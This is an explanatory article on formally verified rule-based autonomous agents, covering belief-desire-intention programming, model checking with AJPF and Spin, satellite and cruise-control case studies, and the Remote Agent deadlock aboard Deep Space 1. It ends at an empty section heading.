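# Verifiable autonomy: formally verified rule-based agents and why deep learning displaced them

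## What the research program set out to do

Verifiable autonomy is a research program in computer science and robotics that dates from the 1990s. Its researchers build machines that act without a human operator. They write the machine's high-level decisions as explicit rules so they can prove, before the machine goes into service, how it will decide.

The need arose in safety certification, the process by which a manufacturer persuades a legal authority that it has found and dealt with the relevant hazards. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) observed that aircraft certifiers usually assume a pilot with the right information and abilities will act to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely analyze the question further. Without a pilot, certifiers can't rely on that assumption, and somebody has to show that the software will make acceptable choices. Fisher and colleagues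 also saw an opportunity, because certifiers have to take a pilot's good intentions on trust, whereas engineers can examine a program's intentions if the programmer wrote them in a form that allows it.

### Autonomous systems and rational agents

Dennis and Fisher, in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, define autonomy as a system's ability to make decisions and act without direct human intervention. An automatic system follows a script, and an adaptive one adjusts continuously to its surroundings through feedback. Their example is a legged robot walking in a straight line, which is adaptive if it takes shorter steps on ice and lifts its legs higher on sand. They would call it autonomous if it could also leave the line to examine an interesting object. They admit that the boundary is often hard to draw, and most working systems share control with a person. One aerospace scale, PACT, runs from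 level 0, where the human does the whole task, to level 5, where the system chooses and acts alone.

Engineers ask what ordinary software does and when. Dennis and Fisher argue that for an autonomous system, they must also ask why it chose one action over another. Plenty of autonomous software provides no answer, so Fisher and colleagues built on the rational agent, a program that has explicit reasons for its choices and can produce them on request. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover patrolling a nuclear waste store. The rover is heading for waypoint B when its sensors detect an obstacle, and it turns to waypoint C. If the operator asks why, the software can retrieve the stored belief about the obstacle and the rule against collisions.

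### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Most rational agents of this kind follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which uses these psychological terms as names for data structures. Beliefs are the program's stored information, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing, using plans that a developer wrote in advance.

The model began in philosophy. In the 1980s Michael Bratman of Stanford University argued against the view that an intention is only a desire joined to a suitable belief. Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives the example of a traveler who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and must work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. A plan to meet an old friend rules out an afternoon limousine, so the traveler weighs speed and cost only for a cab or a bus after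 the meeting. People also tend not to reconsider their intentions. Deliberation takes time, and a person who reopened every plan whenever new information arrived would get little use out of planning. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would have dropped on reflection.

Computers also have limited time to reason, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the argument into a design for an artificial agent whose plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, had already built a working program, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), at SRI International, a research institute in California. They tried it on a robot named Flakey, in the role of an astronaut's assistant on a space station. In their scenario, the robot is fetching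 a wrench when a warning light signals a fault in one of the station's jets. It stops to deal with the fault, then goes back for the wrench. Most planning programs of the time worked out a whole course of action before moving and could not change goals like this.

PRS had a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures (each with a condition for when it applied) and a stack of the procedures under way, which served as its intentions. Georgeff and Ingrand's *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* describes a version for the space shuttle's thrusters that represented the belief that valve v1 is closed as `(position v1 cl)` and the goal of closing it as `(! (position v1 cl))`.

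In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) use air traffic control to explain why an agent should store its intentions separately from its beliefs and desires. A system that sequences landings needs beliefs because no single reading covers the whole wind field, and it needs desires to represent the landing times it is aiming for. Under decision theory, it would recompute the best action whenever something changed, but the wind may change again during the calculation. A conventional program would run to the end regardless of any change. Storing intentions allows a middle course, in which the system keeps to its plan and reconsiders only after a significant change. Their example was OASIS, an air-traffic manager then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. Its sequencing agent kept to a schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or that the next one could no longer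 make its time.

Rao and Georgeff wrote that the purpose of their logic was to build systems that were both practical and formally verifiable. To make the software fast enough, they gave up much of the logic's expressive power. The working version stored only simple facts about the present, with no "if" or "or" among them, and drew its options from a library of prepared plans. These restrictions also made the program far easier to check.

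Fisher and colleagues give a small example of such a plan, which applies when the agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food. The agent adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from data or reward. A learned policy (a rule for choosing actions) might behave exactly as the eating plan does, but it contains no line such as "if there is no food, go to the shop", so nobody can look up the reason for an action.

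A second family of rule-based agents, those built on cognitive architectures, came partly from psychology. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) defines a cognitive architecture as the memories, data formats and processes of an agent that are fixed independently of any task. Working memory holds the current situation and goals. Procedural memory holds rules, whose conditions test working memory and whose actions change it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses a thermostat as a simple example. A thermostat rule might switch on the heating when working memory contains a temperature below the target. Of the two best-known architectures, researchers use ACT-R mainly to model human behavior and Soar mainly to build general AI agents. Both can learn new rules as they run, which most BDI agents do not, so a proof about an agent's original rules may not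 hold after it learns new ones.

### What it means to check an agent

Dennis and Fisher use "verification" to mean checking a product against its specification, and "validation" to mean checking that the specification captures what people really need. Engineers often verify by testing or simulation, which cover only some of the possible runs. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to cover all of them. It either shows that the system meets the specification or gives an example of a run that violates it.

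The eating plan is enough to show how this works. The specification comes first, and for that the researchers use temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time: □ means "at all future moments" and ◇ means "at some future moment". For BDI agents they add B for "the agent believes" and G for "the agent has the goal". The requirement that an agent with the goal of eating will eventually believe it has eaten becomes:

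□(G eat → ◇B eaten)

The developer then runs a model checker, a program that explores every state the system can reach and looks for a violation of the formula. Suppose that the agent has no other plan for eating, and that trips to the shop always succeed. Two initial beliefs matter, one about money and one about food, so there are four cases to try. If the agent has money but no food, the plan runs and the formula holds. If it has neither, no plan applies and the agent never eats, which a developer might have foreseen. But the formula also fails in both cases where it has food, because its only plan applies when it has none. The checker returns such a run as a counterexample, and the developer writes the missing plan.

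Four cases are easy to check, but each further yes-or-no belief doubles the number. Twenty beliefs give more than a million starting points, and a continuous sensor reading gives infinitely many. This growth explains much of how the researchers structured their machines.

### A decision-maker on top of a control system

Fisher and colleagues describe a hybrid architecture with three layers. In an unmanned aircraft, the bottom layer is the hardware, including sensors and propulsion. The middle layer is conventional control software, such as an autopilot, which handles continuous motion. The top layer is the agent, which chooses a destination, leaves the flying to the autopilot, and makes a new decision only when a fault or a change of destination requires one.

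The control layer usually sends the agent an alert when a quantity crosses a threshold, rather than an exact sensor value. The alert is either present or absent. Replacing continuous data with a few symbols is called abstraction, and it reduces the agent's decisions to a discrete set of cases that a model checker can explore. Engineers check the other layers with methods they already trust, using mathematical analysis and simulation for the control software and physical testing for the hardware.

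An older reason for the split, unrelated to proof, was that it kept procedures short enough for a person to follow. For the shuttle thrusters, Georgeff and Ingrand ran two copies of PRS against a simulator. One held the malfunction procedures nearly as written in the shuttle's manuals, and dealt only with pressures and valve positions. The other handled gauges, switches and position indicators. For about two seconds after an astronaut moves a switch, the indicator disagrees with it because the valve is still turning, so the software has to wait before treating the mismatch as a fault. The second copy handled such details, so the procedures in the first could leave them out.

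Legibility is still part of the case for rule-based agents. Luckcuck and colleagues give the rover's executive decisions to a BDI agent because its logic is relatively easy to inspect, and they limit neural networks to narrower jobs such as classifying camera images. Fisher and colleagues likewise list neural networks among the methods of the control layer. The program therefore had a place for learned components from early on, but it would not give them the decisions that a certifier would ask about.

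This approach assumes that someone can separate a system's important choices from the rest and write them down as plans. Fisher and colleagues thought the approach was gaining support, though they conceded that designs without explicit symbols were still common in robotics. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that autonomous systems need both symbolic and neural methods, and that trust in an agent depends partly on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions.

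### People, places and money

NASA's Ames Research Center in California paid for some of the earliest work. *Development of an Expert System for Representing Procedural Knowledge* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1985) was a report to Ames on the ideas that became PRS. Ames then supported both the Flakey experiments and the shuttle study, and its researchers later helped build Remote Agent, which briefly controlled a NASA probe in 1999.

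In Britain the work centered on the University of Liverpool, where Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster developed methods for checking BDI agents. Fisher's list of University of Liverpool *Projects* includes one from 2006 on model checking agent programming languages, and by 2008 the group had Gwendolen, a BDI language that its model checker could examine directly. A project on autonomous space software ran from December 2008 to May 2012. According to the Autonomy and Verification Network, the later Reconfigurable Autonomy project, with partners at Southampton and the Surrey Space Centre, aimed to develop a generic agent that engineers could configure for many platforms. At Georgia Tech, Ronald Arkin published a report in 2007 on building ethical limits into military robots, which was the starting point for the "ethical governor" that blocks forbidden actions.

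The Verifiable Autonomy project ran from September 2014 to March 2019, according to the grant list on the University of Liverpool's *Michael Fisher* page. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, funded it. Fisher led the project from Liverpool, Sandor Veres headed the control engineers at Sheffield, and Alan Winfield headed the roboticists at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The roboticists' task was to build robots that can behave ethically, according to UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy* page. Fisher and Dennis later moved to Manchester, and as others left too, the Liverpool laboratory became a network across several universities. A later government program put £3 million into a "Verifiability Node", which the University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System* page lists under Mohammad Mousavi, Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock.

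The aims that the University of Liverpool published for the EPSRC project covered what the existing method could not yet do. The partners wanted ways to verify agents beyond model checking their programs, and to prove properties involving probability and real time. They planned to identify which ethical or legal requirements were worth verifying, and to build demonstrators to test whether the approach was practical. They also planned to develop reliable ways for a machine to learn skills, plans and possibly goals, and verification methods that could handle such learning. A year before the project began, Fisher and colleagues had written that they had not yet considered learning in any detail. The agents they had checked used plans that a programmer supplied.

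## How a model checker examines a belief-desire-intention agent

The Liverpool group wrote many of those agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language that began as a by-product of work on the group's model checker. A Gwendolen program has some initial beliefs and goals and a library of plans. Each plan takes this form:

trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, usually the arrival of a new goal or belief. The guard is a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals that must hold for the plan to apply. The body is a list of steps, which can be physical actions, changes of belief or new goals. In *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages*, Dennis, Farwer and colleagues named these steps "deeds" to have one word for all three.

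Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a search-and-rescue robot as their first example. It moves over a grid of rubble after an earthquake, looking for a buried person, and its goal is to reach a point where it can leave. Two of its plans, slightly simplified, are:

```
+!leave : { B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y) } ← +found
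+found  : { B at(X,Y) }               ← send(lifter, human(X,Y))
```

Here `+!` marks a new goal, `+` marks a new belief, and capital letters are variables that the interpreter fills in. Under the first plan, a robot that has the goal of leaving and believes a human is in its square records the belief `found`. That belief triggers the second plan, which sends the position to another robot that lifts rubble. Further plans send the searching robot to an unchecked square when its current one is empty.

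An interpreter runs the program by repeating a reasoning cycle. It selects an intention, which is a stack of deeds still to do, and collects the plans whose triggers and guards match. It chooses one of them (by default the first in the list), puts that plan's deeds on the stack and carries out the top one. Then it reads the sensors and any messages, and starts again. Suppose the sensors have just detected a human at square (2,1), where the robot is. In the next cycle the interpreter selects the intention to leave, finds that the first plan applies, and adds the belief `found`. It sends the message to the lifter in a later cycle. A goal like `leave` stays active until the agent believes the goal is achieved, so the robot keeps searching until it finds somebody or runs out of squares.

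### Running the program inside the checker

The first checkers for BDI programs translated the programs into the input language of an existing model checker. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) notes a drawback: someone must then show that the translation is faithful to the original. The Liverpool group instead used program model checking, in which the checker runs the agent program itself. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe their system for this, the MCAPL framework, in *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011).

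MCAPL has two parts. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a Java toolkit for building interpreters for BDI languages. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is an extension of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. Because each interpreter is a Java program, AJPF can run it along with the agent it interprets.

Java PathFinder is a modified version of the virtual machine that runs Java programs. Wherever a program could continue in more than one way, Java PathFinder saves the program's state. For example, two agents might act in either order, or a sensor might or might not report a human. Developers represent the sensor's report as a random draw. An ordinary virtual machine would draw one value and continue, but Java PathFinder follows the run that results from one value, then backtracks to the draw and tries the other. When it reaches a state it has already visited, it drops that run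 because it has already explored whatever follows. It can therefore check a program that runs forever, as long as the number of distinct states is finite.

AJPF tests the property during this search. It represents the property as a Büchi automaton, a state machine that reads an endless run and accepts it if doing so takes the machine through marked states infinitely often. Model checkers build the automaton from the negation of the property, so it accepts exactly the runs that violate it. The automaton advances each time the agent completes a reasoning cycle, and any run it accepts is a counterexample. An "always" requirement is broken at a single moment, while a breach of an "eventually" requirement is usually a loop that the agent can repeat forever without the required event.

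Running the program avoids the translation, but the result still depends on the interpreter being correct. Dennis and colleagues built an AIL interpreter for GOAL, another BDI language, in about two weeks, and acknowledged that they had not proved it equivalent to the language's published definition. This is less of a problem for Gwendolen because, according to *Model Checking AORTA*, AIL's default behavior comes from it.

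### The property language

AJPF adds five operators to temporal logic. Each refers to a named agent, except for P, which refers to the environment.

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is one of its goals and it has selected a plan for achieving it |
| A f | the last action to change the environment was f, and this agent took it |
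| P f | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

Developers combine these with "and", "or", "not", □ (always) and ◇ (eventually). The language is deliberately limited. It cannot express one agent's beliefs about another's, and it has no "for all", so a claim about every square of a three-by-three grid has to mention all nine. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) used a version with an extra operator for intending an action. They checked whether a simulated taxi that could not avoid a crash would steer toward a low-damage obstacle if there was one, and otherwise toward a moderate-damage one.

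For the rescue robots, a typical requirement is:

□(B found_human → ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free))

Whenever the robot believes it has found a human, then eventually either it believes the human is free or it intends to free them. (Dennis and colleagues print the formula without the opening □, which strictly would test only the first moment of a run.)

The second alternative, the intention, is needed because of how the lifting robot decides that the human is free. One version of its program concludes this once the robot has moved some rubble, while another keeps lifting until the sensors report that the area is clear. The sensors might never report that, so nobody can prove that the second version will ever believe the human is free. The checker did prove that a lifter which believes there is a human at some position will eventually either intend to free them or believe that they are free, because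 this depends only on the program.

### A small example with a fault

Louise Dennis's own later paper, also titled *Verifying autonomous systems*, has an example small enough to check by hand. A vehicle's sensors supply two percepts, `obstacle` and `path`. One plan stops the vehicle if it believes there is an obstacle, and the other follows a path if it believes there is one. In Gwendolen style, with a goal of traveling as the trigger, a programmer might write:

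```
+!travel : { B path }     ← follow_path
+!travel : { B obstacle } ← stop
```

The requirement is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop:

□(B obstacle → ◇A stop)

Suppose that the percepts stay the same throughout a run. There are then four runs to explore.

| Percepts | Path plan listed first | Obstacle plan listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | no action | no action |
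| Obstacle only | stops | stops |
| Path only | follows path | follows path |
| Both | follows path (fails) | stops |

With the plans in the order shown in the code, the requirement fails when the agent perceives both. The counterexample reads as follows:

1. The agent has the goal of traveling and believes that there is an obstacle and a path.
2. Both plans apply, and the interpreter selects the first.
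3. The agent follows the path.
4. The sensors report the same two percepts, which returns the agent to line 1.

The agent can repeat this loop forever. The programmer could fix it by swapping the two plans. A more robust fix is to change the guard of the path plan to `{ B path, ~B obstacle }`, where `~B` means "does not believe". The requirement then holds whichever plan comes first. After either fix, the programmer runs the checker again on all four cases.

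Dennis writes that errors like this, where the priorities are wrong when several things happen at once, are typical of what the method finds. They are easy to miss in testing because each plan works when its percept arrives alone.

### Checking beliefs instead of events

Engineers write a conventional safety requirement as □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens in the world. To prove it for a rescue robot, they would need a model of the rubble, the motors and the people. Dennis and colleagues object that any such model contains many assumptions that the user of the proof, and sometimes even the modeler, will not notice.

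They check the agent's beliefs instead, and replace the requirement with □B¬bad. They gloss this as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but that would be □¬B bad, which is true even of an agent with no belief either way. □B¬bad is stronger, because it is true only if the agent believes at every moment that nothing bad is happening. Similarly, they replace a requirement that something good will happen, ◇good, with ◇B good.

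This makes the problem finite, because the checker no longer has to follow the effects of an action through the physical world, only the choices the agent makes given what it believes. It also fits what a certifier asks about replacing a pilot, which is whether the software would make the same decisions as a human operator with the same information. An agent with a faulty sensor could meet the new requirement and still cause harm, so someone must establish separately that its beliefs are correct.

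Dennis and colleagues set out the whole procedure in five steps:

1. Program the agent, and describe what information can reach it and what commands it can give.
2. Model check the agent in an environment that can supply any combination of those inputs, however unlikely.
3. State any assumptions about the real environment as logical formulas, and use them to derive further properties.
4. If the agent changes, go back to step 1. If knowledge of the environment improves, revise step 3.
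5. For a system of several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by logical deduction.

The rescue robot shows how steps 2 and 3 work together. In step 2, each time the robot queried the environment, it received a random answer about whether it could see a human. AJPF proved that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes it has found the human or the area is empty. It also proved that a robot that never believes it sees a human will eventually believe it has been in every square.

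Step 3 uses three assumptions to turn the second result into a statement about the world. The robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the human does not move. Suppose the robot never believes it sees the human. By the result from step 2, it will come to believe that it has been in every square. Under the assumptions, it must then have been in the human's square and believed it saw the human there, which contradicts the supposition. So the robot must find the human. An automated theorem prover confirmed the argument for a three-by-three grid.

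The proof needs every assumption. If the human can crawl from square to square, the robot and the human may keep missing each other, and the proof fails. The assumption about movement is needed because the robot's plans record its new position before giving the command to move, so a robot with a jammed wheel would go on believing that it was crossing the grid.

For step 5, Dennis and colleagues checked the searcher and the lifter separately. The searcher's program guarantees that if it believes it has found a human, it will eventually send a message. The lifter's program (in the version that trusts its own lifting) guarantees that if it receives such a message, it will eventually believe the human is free. Neither program can guarantee that a radio message will arrive, so the proof explicitly assumes that it will. Together, these three statements imply that if the searcher believes it has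 found a human, the lifter will eventually believe the human is free. The checker doesn't have to explore the two programs running together, which could involve every pairing of a searcher state with a lifter state.

### Satellites and cruise control

The rescue code was written for the demonstration, but Dennis and colleagues also applied the method to satellite software that engineers had developed without verification in mind, which makes it a better test. A satellite in low Earth orbit can contact a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so there is good reason to let it handle faults alone. In this system, a group of satellites had to move into formation. Each satellite had thrusters on three axes, and each thruster had two fuel lines, so the agent could switch to the second line if the first burst.

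A program called an abstraction engine, placed between the agent and the control software, turned readings such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" into beliefs such as "a thruster is broken". This made step 1 easy, because the researchers could list every belief the engine could pass on by reading its code. For step 2, they replaced the engine with a random source of the same beliefs.

The engineers had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures, and on physical models in a laboratory, where they pushed the satellites off course by hand. Model checking still found that the agent lacked plans for some cases in which information changed quickly. For instance, a thruster might break after the agent had abandoned the maneuver, or the agent might repair a thruster and then receive a report that it had broken again. The researchers added plans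 for these cases. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method is worth the effort, because the faults remained in working code after two kinds of testing.

The cruise-control study combined the method with a different kind of proof. Other researchers had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with continuous motion, to analyze one car following another. They derived a formula for a safe distance based on the cars' positions, speeds and braking power, and on the reaction time. They then proved that a car that accelerates only when the formula allows it will not hit the car in front. Their model of the car's decisions was very simple and included no goals.

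Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that does have goals. It tries to reach the speed limit, and in a second version it overtakes and returns to the left-hand lane as the British Highway Code requires. They then checked that these additions had not broken the safety rule:

□(A accelerate → B safe)

The agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. A similar formula covers changing lanes. The theorem prover deals with the physics and the model checker with the decisions, and the belief `safe` connects the two. The combined argument depends on the control software calculating `safe` correctly.

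### How the cost grows

If an agent has n independent yes-or-no percepts, its environment can present 2ⁿ combinations at each step. The simpler cruise-control agent has four percepts, for safe distance, speed limit, driver braking and driver accelerating. That gives 16 combinations each time the car acts, and 4,096 possible sequences over three actions. The lane-changing agent has seven percepts, which give 128 combinations. The checker recognizes repeated states, so it doesn't have to follow every sequence to its end, but the number of states still rises steeply.

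The running times below are for AJPF. The satellite results come from Dennis and colleagues, the cruise-control results from *Verifying autonomous systems*, and the litter-robot result from Dennis and colleagues in 2011. The researchers used different computers, so only the broad pattern is informative.

| Agent and conditions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | 33 | 10 seconds |
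| One satellite, any of three thrusters may fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Lead satellite, one formation | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
| Lead satellite, changing formations | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Cruise control, any combination of percepts | 4,906 | 32 minutes |
| Cruise control, some combinations excluded | 1,677 | 8 minutes |
| Two robots collecting and burning litter | 23,655 | 9 hours |

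The first two rows show the effect of adding percepts. Allowing failures raised the number of percepts the environment could supply from two to eight, and the number of states rose about five-hundredfold, although the properties also differed slightly. Long properties also require more computation. When the researchers tried to state the assumption that switching fuel lines works for all three thrusters, the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time, so they instead checked a case in which only one thruster could fail.

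One remedy is to exclude combinations that should not occur. In the cruise-control study, Dennis and colleagues assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This cut the checking time by about three quarters. A real driver may break the second assumption, and a faulty sensor could appear to break the first, so they generated a run-time monitor from the assumptions to warn if either failed on the road. To test the monitor, they removed the code that stopped the driver from accelerating unsafely. The altered program failed the full check but still passed the restricted one. In a motorway simulation, the monitor detected the unsafe acceleration.

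Program model checking is also slow per state. An earlier project had translated a program equivalent to the one for the litter robots so that Spin, a widely used model checker, could check it. Spin explored 333,413 states in 65 seconds, or about 5,000 a second. AJPF took well over a second per state because a single step of the agent involves a great many low-level Java instructions. AJPF was still faster than the group's previous Java-based system, which had taken 18 hours.

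*Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* is a 2014 interview by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser asked whether rational agents would stay transparent as they grew. Fisher replied that the rules remain fairly transparent as their number increases, but that the methods of proof "do not scale so well". He said the aim was to keep the rational agent as small as possible, because verifying a very large one would probably be infeasible. Muehlhauser had compared a system of 100,000 rules with a network of 100,000 nodes. Fisher hoped that a symbolic language could reduce the 100,000 rules to 1,000, or even 100.

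The measurements support Fisher on the difficulty of proof. They give less support to the hope, because none of these studies tried to replace a large network with a small set of rules. The satellite results also suggest that checking even a short program can take a lot of computation if the agent has many percepts.

### Other checkers, and probabilities

Translation remained the main alternative. Yang and Holvoet (2024) review the earlier systems in *Model Checking of vGOAL*. The checker for AgentSpeak, another BDI language, which translated programs for Spin, had been far faster than AJPF on the litter robots, but Yang and Holvoet still consider it inefficient. It also verified an abstract version of the agent, and the translation was hard to follow. A checker for GOAL, which generated the states with the language's own interpreter, outperformed AJPF on block-stacking puzzles, but its developers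 had tried it only on single agents.

Yang and Holvoet's language, vGOAL, extends GOAL. Their software translates vGOAL programs into input for two established model checkers, and they prove that the translated model behaves as the original does, which answers the old objection about faithfulness. They tested it on three mobile robots that carry workpieces around a warehouse. With one delivery per robot, the model had 1,799 states and the analysis took about a minute and a half, but with three deliveries each, the model had 45,743 states and the analysis took more than seven hours, nearly all of it spent generating the model.

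They also offer a shortcut that splits the large problem into 11 smaller ones and finishes in 25 minutes. Any error it finds is real, but their theorem does not guarantee that it finds every error, so a clean result does not prove that the full system is safe.

All these checks treat likely and unlikely events alike. For real machines, engineers often want a probability, since no sensor is right all the time. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove, for example, that if the sensors are right 98% of the time and actions succeed 98% of the time, then in 97% of cases the agent never believes it has reached a bad state. AJPF cannot express that, so in *Two-stage agent program verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2018) extended AJPF to export its model of an agent to other checkers, including PRISM, which calculates probabilities. The largest of their case studies had only 408 states, according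 to Yang and Holvoet.

*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) presents LISA, an agent redesigned to suit PRISM. LISA treats goals as a kind of belief and handles all new events in a single cycle, and both changes reduce the number of states. If every plan has a different triggering condition, the program becomes a Markov chain, a model in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. If two plans share a condition, the model leaves the choice between them open, and PRISM can calculate the highest and lowest probability of success. The agent can also run these queries while operating, to compare the likely results of its options. The designer has to supply the probability of each percept and of each action's outcome.

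## Tests on a spacecraft and on simulated unmanned aircraft

Dennis and colleagues tried their satellite agent in simulation and on laboratory models. NASA had already gone further in May 1999 by letting a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test new technology. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had model checked part of the program two years earlier. In flight, the program stopped working because of an error of a kind they had already found. The case shows that model checking can add to testing, but that checking one component provides little evidence about the others.

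### How Remote Agent worked

Ames built Remote Agent with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Mission controllers usually send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they could give Remote Agent goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

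The program had three components. One of them, the planner, turned goals into a schedule of tasks. Working out the orbit required photographs of asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for asteroids to use, scheduled the photographs, and added a turn if the camera would be pointing the wrong way.

The executive carried out the schedule by breaking each task into commands and maintaining the conditions the task needed. For example, if a device had to stay on for an hour and the executive detected that it was off, the executive turned it back on.

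The third component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It looked for a combination of component states, such as "open" or "stuck closed", that would explain the sensor readings given the commands. It could sometimes recommend a remedy without identifying the exact fault. In one scenario, an error in the probe's orientation implied that one of two thruster valves had stuck, and Livingstone recommended changing to a control mode that would work whichever valve it was.

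Each component consisted of a general reasoning engine and a model of the spacecraft. Engineers would keep the engines and write new models for another mission. Remote Agent based its decisions on explicit goals and descriptions that people could read, as BDI agents do, although it was not a BDI agent.

### The check in 1997

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that in April and May 1997 they used the model checker Spin on the core services of the executive. These services kept tasks from interfering with one another, for example when one needed the camera on and another needed it off. A task had to lock a condition in a table before establishing it. A separate database recorded which conditions held on the spacecraft. If a locked condition failed, the table no longer matched the database, and a background process called a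 daemon had to detect the mismatch and interrupt the tasks that relied on the condition.

The programmers had written the executive in Lisp, which Spin cannot read, so the researchers translated it by hand into Spin's own language. They left out whatever did not affect the lock table, which reduced the code from about 3,000 lines to 500. The translation took 12 person-weeks. Verification took about one more week, most of it human effort, since Spin explored each version of the model in at most 20 seconds.

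They checked two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it must eventually stop:

□(property_broken → ◇tasks_informed)

They found five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency that made some code run twice. In the first case, the daemon could interrupt a task just as it was releasing a lock, leaving the lock in place after the task ended. The programmers had protected all the code except the release itself against such an interruption.

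The error that later mattered was in the daemon, whose code amounted to this:

```
repeat forever:
    compare the lock table with the database; repair any mismatch
    if the event counter has not changed since the last check:
        wait for the next event
```

An event is any change to the table or the database. It sends a signal, which wakes the daemon if it is waiting, and it also increases a counter, which tells the daemon whether anything changed while it was busy. Spin produced the following counterexample:

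1. The daemon compares the table with the database and finds no mismatch.
2. It reads the counter, which has not changed, so its next step is to wait.
3. Before it starts waiting, a condition fails on the spacecraft. The counter goes up and the signal goes out, but nothing is waiting for it.
4. The daemon starts waiting for a signal that has already passed.

The daemon is now asleep when it should be dealing with a fault. This is a race condition, an error that occurs only when concurrent processes reach certain points in a particular order. Testers can run such a program many times without an event falling between steps 2 and 4, whereas Spin tries every order. The researchers proposed putting the test and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

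Nobody proved that the 500-line model preserved every error in the original, so it may have hidden some. But all five errors found in the model were present in the Lisp code, and the programmers said they would probably not have found them otherwise.

### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of the probe on the morning of May 17, 1999. At about seven the next morning, controllers realized that it had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The probe was healthy and most of the program was still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out its plan. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then ended the run, which had achieved about 70% of its objectives. By late afternoon they had found the cause.

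Two threads (parts of the executive that ran concurrently) took turns signaling each other. The first thread checked its event counter, found no change and then began to wait, with no critical section around the two steps. The second thread's signal arrived between them. The first thread did not register it and went to sleep, so it never sent the signal that the second thread needed, and the second went to sleep too. This deadlock halted the plan. The same mistake in the daemon would have left a fault unattended.

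The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. The team wrote a correction, but the mission's managers chose not to send it to the probe, because it needed more testing and the error seemed very unlikely to recur. On Friday the uncorrected software ran a new six-hour scenario. A message about the ion engine failed to reach Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state was wrong, but this did no harm and the run completed the remaining objectives.

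That same Friday, the verification researchers at Ames began testing whether their tools could have caught the deadlock. The Remote Agent team gave them the source code without saying where the error was. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modeled them, and on Sunday the model checker reported the deadlock. However, the researchers knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both groups recognized the pattern from 1997. The test therefore shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but it is weaker evidence that one can find an error nobody suspects.

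In his slides *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, Charles Pecheur, who took part, answered the question of whether verification could have found the bug with "V&V [verification and validation] found it... two years ago!" This is slightly overstated. The 1997 study found the same mistake in the daemon, but the code that failed in flight was in a different part of the executive, and the programmers wrote it after the study ended.

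Before the flight, the researchers verified a simplified model of one part of one component. They wanted to evaluate the technique, not approve the software, and they lacked the resources to cover the whole executive. Remote Agent qualified for flight through conventional testing, backed by a "safety net" that let controllers or the probe's own fault protection shut it off with a single command. Bernard and colleagues concede that their tests concentrated on the models of the spacecraft and exercised the reasoning engines only as a side effect. They recommend formal methods for the engines because several missions could share the cost.

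Pecheur describes further experiments at Ames on the models themselves. The researchers translated a small sample of the planner's model by hand, without its timing, and wrote a program to translate Livingstone models automatically. Pecheur also warns that a system with a correct engine and a correct model might still fail to recognize a fault. Checking the two together would require modeling the engine's reasoning too, and he expects the number of states to be huge.

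### Where Java PathFinder came from

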